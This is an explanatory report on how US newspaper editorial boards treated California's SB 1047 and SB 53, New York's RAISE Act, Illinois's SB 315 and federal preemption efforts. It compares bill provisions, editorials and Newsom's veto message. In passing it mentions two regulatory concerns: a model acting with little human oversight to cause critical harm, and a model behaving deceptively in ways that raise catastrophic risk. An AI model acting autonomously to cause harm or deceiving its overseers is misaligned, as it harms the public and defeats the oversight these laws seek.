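# US newspaper editorial boards on state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

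## What were the bills, and what does a newspaper editorial represent?

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bills dealt mainly with catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large damage from events such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. California's governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both narrower, became law in 2025, followed by Illinois's narrower SB 315 in July 2026. Starting in 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws or stop states from enforcing them.

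AI companies, trade groups and AI safety campaigners lobbied on these measures, and some newspapers took sides in editorials, which state a paper's own position.

### How a newspaper arrives at an editorial

A newspaper's editorials are usually unsigned and produced by its editorial board, a group of opinion editors and writers that sometimes includes the publisher or owner. Boards vary in size. *About The Times' editorial board* (2006) described a Los Angeles Times board of 11 that met three times a week for about an hour. The Minneapolis Star Tribune (2022) listed seven members, with the publisher as an adviser. At The Spokesman-Review, in Spokane, Washington, editorials gave the consensus view of two people, the publisher and the opinion editor.

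Ideas for editorials come from the news, from board members' own sources and from visitors. The Star Tribune's board met politicians, government officials, community leaders and citizens' groups, and the Los Angeles Times board often received people from politics, academia and business. Board members also interview sources much as reporters do, though they quote them less. Companies and campaign groups therefore have an ordinary, open way to put their case to a board before an editorial appears, but readers will often not learn who met the board.

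The board then has to settle on a position. At the Los Angeles Times, members needed consensus in the group to write an editorial endorsing a position, editors held a veto, and the paper's past positions guided new ones, as precedent guides a court. At the Star Tribune, the editorial page editor decided when members disagreed. The paper leaves off the byline because the writer might not fully agree with the editorial. An editorial is therefore evidence of what an institution decided to say, but weak evidence of what any one journalist there believes. It is no evidence of what the newsroom thinks, since reporters and news editors at these papers have no part in it.

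Owners can overrule boards. According to the Los Angeles Times guide, the editors answered to a publisher with "an even bigger say". In October 2024 the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, blocked the board's planned endorsement of Kamala Harris for president, and the editorials editor, Mariel Garza, resigned, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Los Angeles Times editorials editor resigns after owner blocks presidential endorsement* (2024). The last board member, Carla Hall, took a buyout in February 2025. She told the same magazine that she saw no clear future for a board of one (*Last Member of LA Times Editorial Board Takes Buyout*, 2025). The board that spoke for the paper during the fight over SB 1047 was gone before the Legislature passed SB 53.

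On the day Hall announced her departure, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of The Washington Post, narrowed the paper's opinion section to defending personal liberties and free markets. Kellman (2025), in *Washington Post owner Jeff Bezos says opinion pages will defend free market*, reported that the opinion editor resigned over the change. According to Washington City Paper, the Post's owners had always been able to use the editorial page for their own views, but more often its writers had debated the positions among themselves. Anyone comparing a paper's 2024 and 2026 editorials has to allow for changes in who writes them and what instructions the writers are given.

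Op-eds and columns are easy to confuse with editorials, but this report does not count them, or news reports, as a newspaper's position. An op-ed is a signed article that speaks only for its author. The name comes from its place in print, opposite the editorial page, where the Los Angeles Times ran regular columnists and outside contributors, as it explained in *To Our Readers*. Publishing an op-ed by a legislator or an AI executive does not mean the paper supports their position. A column is one writer's regular signed work, even when the writer sits on the editorial board. Two of the seven members of the Star Tribune's board also wrote columns under their own names. A news report describes an event or a dispute and should convey the main perspectives on it.

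Newspaper chains make editorials harder to count. In April 2024, dozens of papers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital ran the same editorial against Google, which had threatened to remove California news from its search results. Axios' *Dozens of Alden newspapers run coordinated editorials slamming Google* (2024) reported that the Boston Herald labeled it "Editorial", the Hartford Courant labeled it "Staff Report", and the San Jose Mercury News credited its own board and that of the East Bay Times. A person familiar with the process told Axios that management had offered the text without requiring papers to run it, and that some didn't.

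A year later, Alden's papers ran another shared editorial, which opposed proposals by OpenAI and Google to loosen copyright limits on AI training. More than 60 dailies were due to print it. Alden was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright at the time. According to Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025), the leaders of Alden's two newspaper groups typically make such decisions, not the papers' own boards. It would therefore be a serious error to count the editorial as the independent views of 60 newspapers.

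The same caution applies within California. According to The Trust Project's *MediaNews Group*, one Alden subsidiary, the Southern California News Group, directly owns 11 papers, including the Orange County Register and the Los Angeles Daily News. An editorial published in several of a chain's papers therefore counts as one position.

### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, and the Legislature gave it final passage on August 29, 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent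 less than these sums on training or adapting models had no duties as a developer under the bill. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

The bill called catastrophic harm "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

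Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The shutdown duty covered only training and copies the developer controlled, so a company that had released a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to switch off other people's copies. Developers also had to take reasonable care that their models, and modified versions of them, did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the bill did not limit this duty to copies they controlled. Much of the argument about open models, which outsiders can download and alter, concerned this difference between the two duties.

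Before releasing a model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, file a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Cloud computing companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the resources those customers were using.

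The bill gave enforcement to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a violation and sue for damages, including punitive damages. The largest fines were up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if that computation cost $100 million. The attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In 2024 the bill was described both as punishing developers for harm and as regulating them before any harm occurred, and both descriptions had a basis in the text.

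The whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who used it. A separate part of the bill set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing service that would widen access to computing power for research. That part depended on the Legislature funding it in a budget.

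Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

### The laws that followed

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. A state Senate analysis, California Legislature (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's whistleblower protection and CalCompute but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It requires disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports about their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that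 office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. Most of these duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law took effect in January 2026.

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a form much closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the bill as passed applied to models above both the 10²⁶-operation threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. That version also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*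 (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* traces the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

Hochul signed the rewritten RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It "closely tracks" SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The date of an editorial on the act matters because praise or criticism from the summer of 2025 concerned a release ban and fines of up to $30 million, and neither is in the law that New York will enforce.

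Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It has the same requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports, and adds annual audits by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Most of the rest of the law takes effect a year earlier. The revenue threshold for the audits is $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

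No other state requires such audits, though SB 1047 would have done so two years earlier. The Illinois version is milder. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have examined whether a developer met all the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care to prevent critical harm. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the Illinois audit as checking whether companies keep to the standards they set for themselves. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it.

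| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Incident reports | Maximum fines | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safeguards, shutdown capability, safety protocol, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | Attorney general could sue for damages |
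| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None added |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | No private right to sue |
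| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Largely as in SB 53 | Published safety framework, transparency reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None added |
| SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Large frontier developers; audits above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, whistleblower channel, yearly independent audit | Required | $1 million, then $3 million | Only the attorney general can enforce |

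Opponents of state regulation call the result a "patchwork", meaning that a company faces different AI laws in different states. The word has spread well beyond them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, uses it as a neutral description. Supporters describe the same three laws as the start of a national standard. Dougherty (2026), covering the Illinois signing for Capitol News Illinois, reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. The laws' rules on frontier models became more alike when New York rewrote its act, then somewhat less alike when Illinois added audits.

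### Federal preemption

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption where Congress has not spelled it out, for instance when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state law. One sentence in SB 1047 provided that the bill would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it.

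Congress could preempt state rules by setting a national safety standard and barring states from adding to it, or it could bar state rules without setting a standard. Newspapers that wanted one national law did not necessarily want preemption without a standard. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but can use one to direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court or agencies to attach conditions to federal money.

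The federal attempts came in this order:

- **May to July 2025:** The House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1.
- **November and December 2025:** Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed.
- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.
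- **2026:** The administration pressed Congress for a single federal AI law to replace differing state ones, and members of Congress proposed bills.

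## How did newspapers divide over SB 1047?

The Los Angeles Times endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, a week before the Legislature gave it final approval. The Economist, a British weekly, opposed it. After Newsom's veto, the Financial Times said lawmakers should rework the rules. The Southern California News Group, which owns the Orange County Register, reportedly said some other AI laws dealt with actual problems. Searches found no other editorials on the bill, but they did not cover every large paper.

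| Newspaper | Date of editorial | Position on SB 1047 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | August 22, 2024 | For | The editorial itself |
| The Economist | By late August 2024 | Against | A summary by a supporter of the bill |
| Financial Times | Between September 29 and October 10, 2024 | Rework the rules; view of the veto unclear | Quotations in two replies |
| Southern California News Group | Around the time of the veto | Unclear; favored laws on actual problems | One sentence in an article by an opponent of the bill |
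| Wall Street Journal, Sacramento Bee, Mercury News and East Bay Times, Bloomberg | None found | Unknown | One search by name for each |
| The Washington Post | None found | Unknown | One search covering several papers at once |
| San Francisco Chronicle, San Diego Union-Tribune, The New York Times | Unchecked | Unknown | No search |

Searches found only the Los Angeles Times editorial in full. This account of the other three boards' editorials relies on people who argued against them or cited them in support, and who chose which parts to quote.

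### The Los Angeles Times endorsement

The Los Angeles Times editorial board called the bill "an important first step in responsible AI development" in *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, published on August 22, 2024. The board did not discuss Wiener's August 15 amendments, which followed advice from the industry and dropped the penalty of perjury and a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it the next day by 30 to 9.

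The board began with the recent history of AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Microsoft, Google and Meta rushed to release their own AI products, and venture capitalists put billions of dollars into startups. People who worked on the technology warned that it was developing faster than anyone had expected and that companies might release products before they were safe. In spring 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders asked for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and technology executives urged lawmakers to write regulations. The board described Wiener as responding to these warnings. It relied on the judgment of people who built and studied AI models, and did not try to show for itself that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

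The board then distinguished SB 1047, as a bill about catastrophe, from the dozens of other AI bills before the Legislature on subjects such as election misinformation and protecting artists' work. It mentioned the bill's testing and safeguards, the attorney general's power to sue, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It left out the shutdown requirement, the audits, the ban on risky releases, and the computing-power and cost thresholds that Newsom later objected to.

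Newspapers gave the bill's opponents a fair hearing but answered only some of them. Technology companies, investors and some researchers argued that the bill would make developers liable for what users did with their models. They said developers would then share their models less freely and innovation in California would suffer. Eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom that the bill was premature, with a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", and that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses such as deepfakes in election ads and revenge porn.

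The board replied to the members of Congress that the state could address both present misuse of AI and future harms. It thought there were "plenty of good bills" on present misuse, and that these were no reason to neglect the future harms experts wanted lawmakers to prevent. It gave no comparable reply on liability. It came closest by quoting a letter from prominent AI researchers who supported the bill and called it "a remarkably light-touch piece of legislation" given the scale of the risks. The editorial reported the worry about open models but did not answer it.

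The board warned against "sitting on the sidelines for too long", noting that lawmakers were still catching up on data privacy and trying to limit the harm from social media. It added that technology executives had previously welcomed regulation in public and then lobbied hard against specific proposals, which gave readers a reason to discount the companies' objections without examining each one.

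Finally, the board wrote that the federal government would "ideally" lead, to avoid a patchwork of state policies. The bill's opponents often made the same point, but the board still supported the bill because it did not expect Congress to act. Federal bills on data privacy and children's online safety had stalled for years, and House Republicans had already ruled out supporting new AI regulation. California had gone first on net neutrality (rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally), data privacy and children's online safety. The board argued that a California AI law could push the federal government to set standards, and would serve as a "backstop" until it did.

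The board even expected that federal standards "could supersede state regulation". It thus supported a state law that it would have been content to see replaced by a federal standard. Nothing in the editorial would justify removing the state law without a replacement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported SB 1047, welcomed the endorsement but doubted that the board had thought much about how the bill would work in practice. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a round-up from late August 2024, he described the board as taking an "outside view", meaning that it judged the bill by how similar cases had gone. The editorial supports his reading, because nearly every step in its argument would apply equally well to a different catastrophic-harm bill, including one without audits or with another threshold. The endorsement is good evidence that the board wanted California to regulate catastrophic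 risk, but much weaker evidence that it had compared SB 1047's particular duties with the alternatives.

Besides its editorial, the Times published guest articles on the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) ran one on August 8 about whether the bill was a necessary step to keep AI responsible. In *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, published on September 19 while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, Herbert Lin (2024) argued that making the bill law was the best way to improve it. He reached the same conclusion as the board through his own reasoning.

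The Los Angeles Times' news report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) listed the paper's own editorial board among the bill's supporters, alongside the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers. It listed Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, as opponents.

### The Economist's opposition

Mowshowitz tried to collect every position on the final version of the bill and found only two from major media. The other was an editorial in The Economist. According to his round-up, the magazine called belief in the possibility of catastrophic harm "quasi-religious", dismissed the bill on that ground, and asked for regulation of more ordinary harms instead. He thought the editorial was bad and complained that it gave no argument for calling the belief quasi-religious.

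Because Mowshowitz opposed The Economist's editorial, his account is a more reliable guide to its position than to its reasoning. The editorial may have made an argument that he didn't consider one. If his summary is right, though, The Economist and the Los Angeles Times disagreed about whether the danger was real. The Times's board treated AI researchers' warnings as expert testimony and a reason to act before any disaster, while The Economist treated belief in such disasters as something closer to faith. On that view, there is no need to consider the questions about Congress or liability, since a law against an unreal danger would have only drawbacks.

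### The Southern California News Group and "actual problems"

The Southern California News Group's position is harder to determine. Three searches did not find its editorial, which is known only from one sentence in Steven Greenhut's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, an article for The American Spectator, a conservative magazine. Greenhut, who worked for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was relieved by the veto. He considered some of the AI bills Newsom had signed that session "dubious", but wrote that they at least dealt with actual problems rather than imaginary ones, as the news group's editorial had explained.

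Greenhut's sentence is about the bills that Newsom signed and does not include the board's verdict on SB 1047. It is also unclear whether "imaginary" was the board's word or Greenhut's. The editorial may have appeared before the veto, because Newsom had been signing AI bills for weeks by then.

A board's praise for laws that address actual problems makes it reasonable to guess, but does not establish, that the board had little sympathy for SB 1047, the session's best-known bill about a disaster that had not happened. The Los Angeles Times approved of bills on present misuse of AI and endorsed SB 1047 in the same editorial. To oppose SB 1047 because it did not address an actual problem, a board would also have to believe that catastrophic harm was too speculative to legislate about, or that lawmakers had to choose between laws on present problems and laws on possible disasters.

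Greenhut called the effort to prevent a catastrophe far-fetched. He objected that the bill would have set a national standard in practice and let the state dictate how companies built their models. He also quoted a letter from technology trade groups that called the harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". These arguments appear in a signed article that does not attribute them to the news group's board.

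### The Financial Times after the veto

The Financial Times published an editorial on the veto within eleven days. Two letters of reply, from opposite sides of the debate, quote the editorial.

Hodan Omaar discussed the board's position in *California legislators not equipped to rework AI law* (2024), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. She reported that the board thought getting AI regulation right was worth the effort and suggested that lawmakers "rework and clarify vague rules". Omaar agreed that it was worth the effort, but argued that better definitions or different thresholds would leave legislators with the same problem, because they did not yet know enough about how harm from AI might come about and change over time.

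The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for binding safety rules, made the opposite complaint in its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* (2024). The letter denied that the rules needed reworking and asked lawmakers to pass them swiftly, at either the state or the federal level. It agreed with the board that safety rules would be better "hashed out and enacted at a federal level", but said Congress was bogged down in an election year and states could not wait.

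The letters suggest that the board accepted the need for safety rules, found SB 1047's rules vague, and preferred national ones. They do not establish whether it welcomed the veto, since a board with those opinions could think either that Newsom was right to send the bill back or that he should have signed it and let the Legislature repair it later. The board's wording is also slightly uncertain, because the Center for AI Policy quoted it as wanting lawmakers to "rework the proposed rules" while Omaar quoted the phrase about vague ones.

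The Financial Times and the Los Angeles Times both preferred federal rules, but they differed on what to do in the meantime. The Los Angeles Times wanted SB 1047 passed as it stood because it expected nothing from Congress. The Financial Times apparently wanted the bill rewritten first. Omaar's letter was about California's legislators, which suggests that the Financial Times thought California could rewrite it without waiting for Washington.

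### Papers with no known editorial

Searches by name found no editorial on SB 1047 in the Wall Street Journal, the Sacramento Bee, the Mercury News and East Bay Times, or Bloomberg. A search that combined The Washington Post with other papers found none in the Post. One search per paper could easily miss an editorial behind a paywall or under a headline that doesn't mention the bill. The positions of the San Francisco Chronicle, the San Diego Union-Tribune and The New York Times have not been checked.

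Mowshowitz's round-up gives some independent support for a low count, because he was following the bill closely and had good reason to report another endorsement. However, it covers only what he considered major media, and only up to late August. Greenhut, by contrast, wrote that "other media outlets were aghast" at the veto, which might suggest many critical editorials. His examples were a Politico headline and a description of the veto in The Washington Post as a major win for technology companies and venture capitalists, and he identified neither as an editorial.

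The gaps matter most for California. The Mercury News and the Chronicle serve the region where many of the AI companies have offices, and the Bee covers the state capital. Without those papers' editorials, if they exist, nobody can tell whether most of the state's large papers agreed with the Los Angeles Times or none did.

### Newsom's veto message

Lobbying over the bill was so intense that Newsom said it "had created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM. Newsom (2024) began his veto message with the industry's importance to California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power needed to develop a model or on its actual risks.

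Newsom objected to the size threshold on two grounds. Smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also, in his view, imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

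Both complaints follow from the idea that size is a poor measure of danger, but they call for different laws. A bill meant to stop small models from causing a catastrophe would cover more models than SB 1047 did, while one meant to spare harmless uses from strict rules would cover less. Newsom did not choose between them. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so he must have been willing to accept some regulation by size. He may have tolerated a rough measure of danger in SB 53 because its main consequence was disclosure.

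Newsom's veto message largely supported the bill's purpose. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he wanted safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California should have no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it would have to be based on evidence and science, including an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

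As examples of that approach, he cited the federal US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks and his own administration's studies of threats to California's infrastructure. He also mentioned signing more than a dozen bills "regulating specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days.

Commentators emphasized different parts of Newsom's veto message. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of the institutions he planned to consult on next steps, noted that he had affirmed the bill's safety objectives. Greenhut praised him for considering the effect on a growing industry and thought he seemed to accept that rules should address demonstrable harm. Mowshowitz reviewed the message line by line in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (2024) and objected to its opening description of the bill. He wrote that the "safeguards and policies" the bill would have required were mostly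 having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

### How the veto compared with the editorials

Newsom was closer to the Los Angeles Times than to The Economist on whether catastrophic harm was worth legislating about. He and the Times's board both accepted that the state should act before a disaster and thought that inaction in Congress strengthened the case for a California law. A paper that considered the danger imaginary could welcome his veto, but his veto message did not give that as a reason.

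Newsom rejected the bill's design, which the Los Angeles board had said little about. The board had written of "the most powerful AI models" without asking whether computing power and cost were the right way to identify them. Its reply to the members of Congress, that the state could regulate both present uses and future dangers, came closest to addressing his objection. But Newsom could have agreed and still vetoed the bill, because he objected to how SB 1047 measured future danger.

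The board and Newsom also disagreed about timing. The board thought the history of social media showed that waiting is harmful, and that an imperfect law could serve until a federal one arrived. Newsom said that he did not want to wait either, but he would not "settle for a solution" that lacked the evidence he was asking for. The board thought a flawed safety law was better than none for a year or two, at least if the flaws were no worse than those it had reported. Newsom thought such a law could itself do harm by falsely reassuring the public and holding back useful innovation.

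The Financial Times reportedly complained that the bill was vague, an objection Newsom did not raise directly. In his message, he faulted the bill for measuring the wrong thing, which even a clear rule can do. Omaar's reply to the paper was closer to Newsom's reasoning than the editorial was, because she also thought lawmakers lacked evidence about how harm would occur.

The Southern California News Group's reported preference for laws on actual problems matches the focus on "specific, known risks" in Newsom's veto message. Newsom, however, presented the bills he had signed as part of a larger effort that would still have to address catastrophic risks, and he promised to keep working on it with the Legislature. SB 53 was the first major result. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop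 new AI safety plans*).

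## Did the narrower laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, change editorial opinion?

The available evidence doesn't show whether the narrower laws changed editorial opinion. Searches found no newspaper editorial on SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, and so no board that opposed SB 1047 and then accepted a milder law, or that supported SB 1047 and then endorsed a successor. The closest result was a December 2025 Bloomberg editorial that questioned state regulation of AI in general.

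| Law | Period | No editorial found in | Not searched, or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | July to October 2025 | Southern California News Group (including the Orange County Register), Mercury News and East Bay Times, San Francisco Chronicle, The Washington Post, Bloomberg | Not searched: Los Angeles Times, Sacramento Bee, Wall Street Journal |
| RAISE Act | June 2025 to early 2026 | Any paper | Uncertain whether searches covered each of these: The New York Times, Daily News, New York Post, Newsday, Albany Times Union, Buffalo News, Wall Street Journal |
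| SB 315 | 2026 | Chicago Tribune | Not searched: Chicago Sun-Times, Crain's Chicago Business |

These results are weak evidence that the papers published nothing, because the search index seemed to include few newspaper opinion pages. The most important gap is the Los Angeles Times, the only paper known to have endorsed SB 1047. Its last board member had left by the time the Legislature passed SB 53, but no search was run to check whether the paper still published an editorial on the bill.

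### Which of the 2024 objections SB 53 met

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, his veto message led to an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its report emphasized whistleblower protections and rules that matched leading safety practices. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations, and published praise for the bill from AI researchers, startup founders and civil society groups. One of them, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, called it "a reasonable and well-informed approach".

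Legislators narrowed SB 53 further as it advanced. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change some of its main definitions by regulation. In the final version, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature change them.

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that all three would make large developers publish their safety protocols. It thought state bills had shifted from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

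SB 53 created no new liability for harm. That was a substantial concession for a newspaper that had worried about liability, and it largely removed an objection that the Los Angeles Times board had left unanswered in 2024.

SB 53 also addressed part of the Financial Times's reported complaint about vague rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and avoid unreasonable risk, and a court might have had to decide what those words meant. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety methods and then holds them to what they publish. Developers can more easily know whether they are complying, partly because the law leaves the hardest safety decisions to them. An editorial board could therefore reasonably call SB 53 either clearer or weaker than SB 1047.

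The change did much less to persuade anyone who shared The Economist's reported view that belief in AI catastrophe was "quasi-religious". SB 53 is still a law about catastrophic risk, and although its lower cost makes it easier to tolerate, these skeptics would still consider it a waste of effort to publish plans for preventing an imaginary disaster. The same applies to the Southern California News Group, whose board, according to Greenhut, had favored laws on actual problems. These boards had the least reason to change their minds, though no later editorial has turned up to test that.

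*How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), by the technology editor of the news site Semafor, called SB 53 a more modest step than the "more punitive" bill of the year before but still raised doubts about it. Albergotti wrote that AI companies opposed the bill because they saw it as a first step toward heavier regulation. OpenAI had warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which had come up in arguments over the state's housing shortage. Albergotti also reported that the White House saw the bill as another reason to block state AI laws. Semafor labeled these opinions "Reed's view", so they do not count as an editorial.

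The objection that a bill is a first step toward further laws is harder to answer by narrowing the bill, because no amendment to SB 53 could bind a future legislature. A board that accepted this objection could have opposed SB 53 even if it found nothing seriously wrong with the text.

By the time Newsom signed it, SB 53 looked much less like a defeat for the industry. The public broadcaster KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The governor's office titled its 2025 announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* and promised "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while allowing innovation to continue.

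### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York offered editorial boards a clearer choice, because in December 2025 they could have compared two versions of the RAISE Act. The version the Legislature passed in June, which was before Hochul for six months, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

On December 9, Hochul sent legislators a "redline", a copy of the bill marked with her proposed changes. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, compared this power to a line-item veto, although legislators have to agree to the changes. If they do, the governor signs the original bill and the Legislature passes the changes afterward as "chapter amendments". According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, the redline started a ten-day period, not counting Sundays, in which she had to sign the bill, veto it or reach a deal.

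Two people who had reviewed Hochul's redline of the RAISE Act told Issie Lapowsky of Transformer, a publication about AI, that the governor had replaced the entire bill with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes. Lapowsky's article, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, was the first to report this. Sources for Axios and Dayen gave similar accounts.

| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | As finally amended, 2026 |
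|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Release prohibited | No ban | No ban |
| Published safety document | A protocol, with specific safety requirements | A framework describing the general approach | A framework describing safety measures "in detail" |
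| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if someone might die | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change from spending to revenue would matter most for a young company. As Lapowsky pointed out, a developer could build a powerful model before it had much income. The original bill's main provisions would have covered that developer, but Hochul's would not. Her version also required companies to publish their safety test results, but did not stop them from releasing a model that failed the tests.

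The proposal removed a provision on "knowledge distillation", in which a company uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Legislators had included the provision so that the act would cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained models this way. One of Lapowsky's sources said of the change, "They just let China off the hook."

Another disagreement was over when a company would have to report a problem. The original bill required a report once a developer had "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm. Lapowsky wrote that Hochul's text would require one only after harm had occurred. That slightly overstates the difference, at least for the final law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) explains that the incidents developers must report mostly involve severe harm,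 but also include deceptive behavior by a model if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

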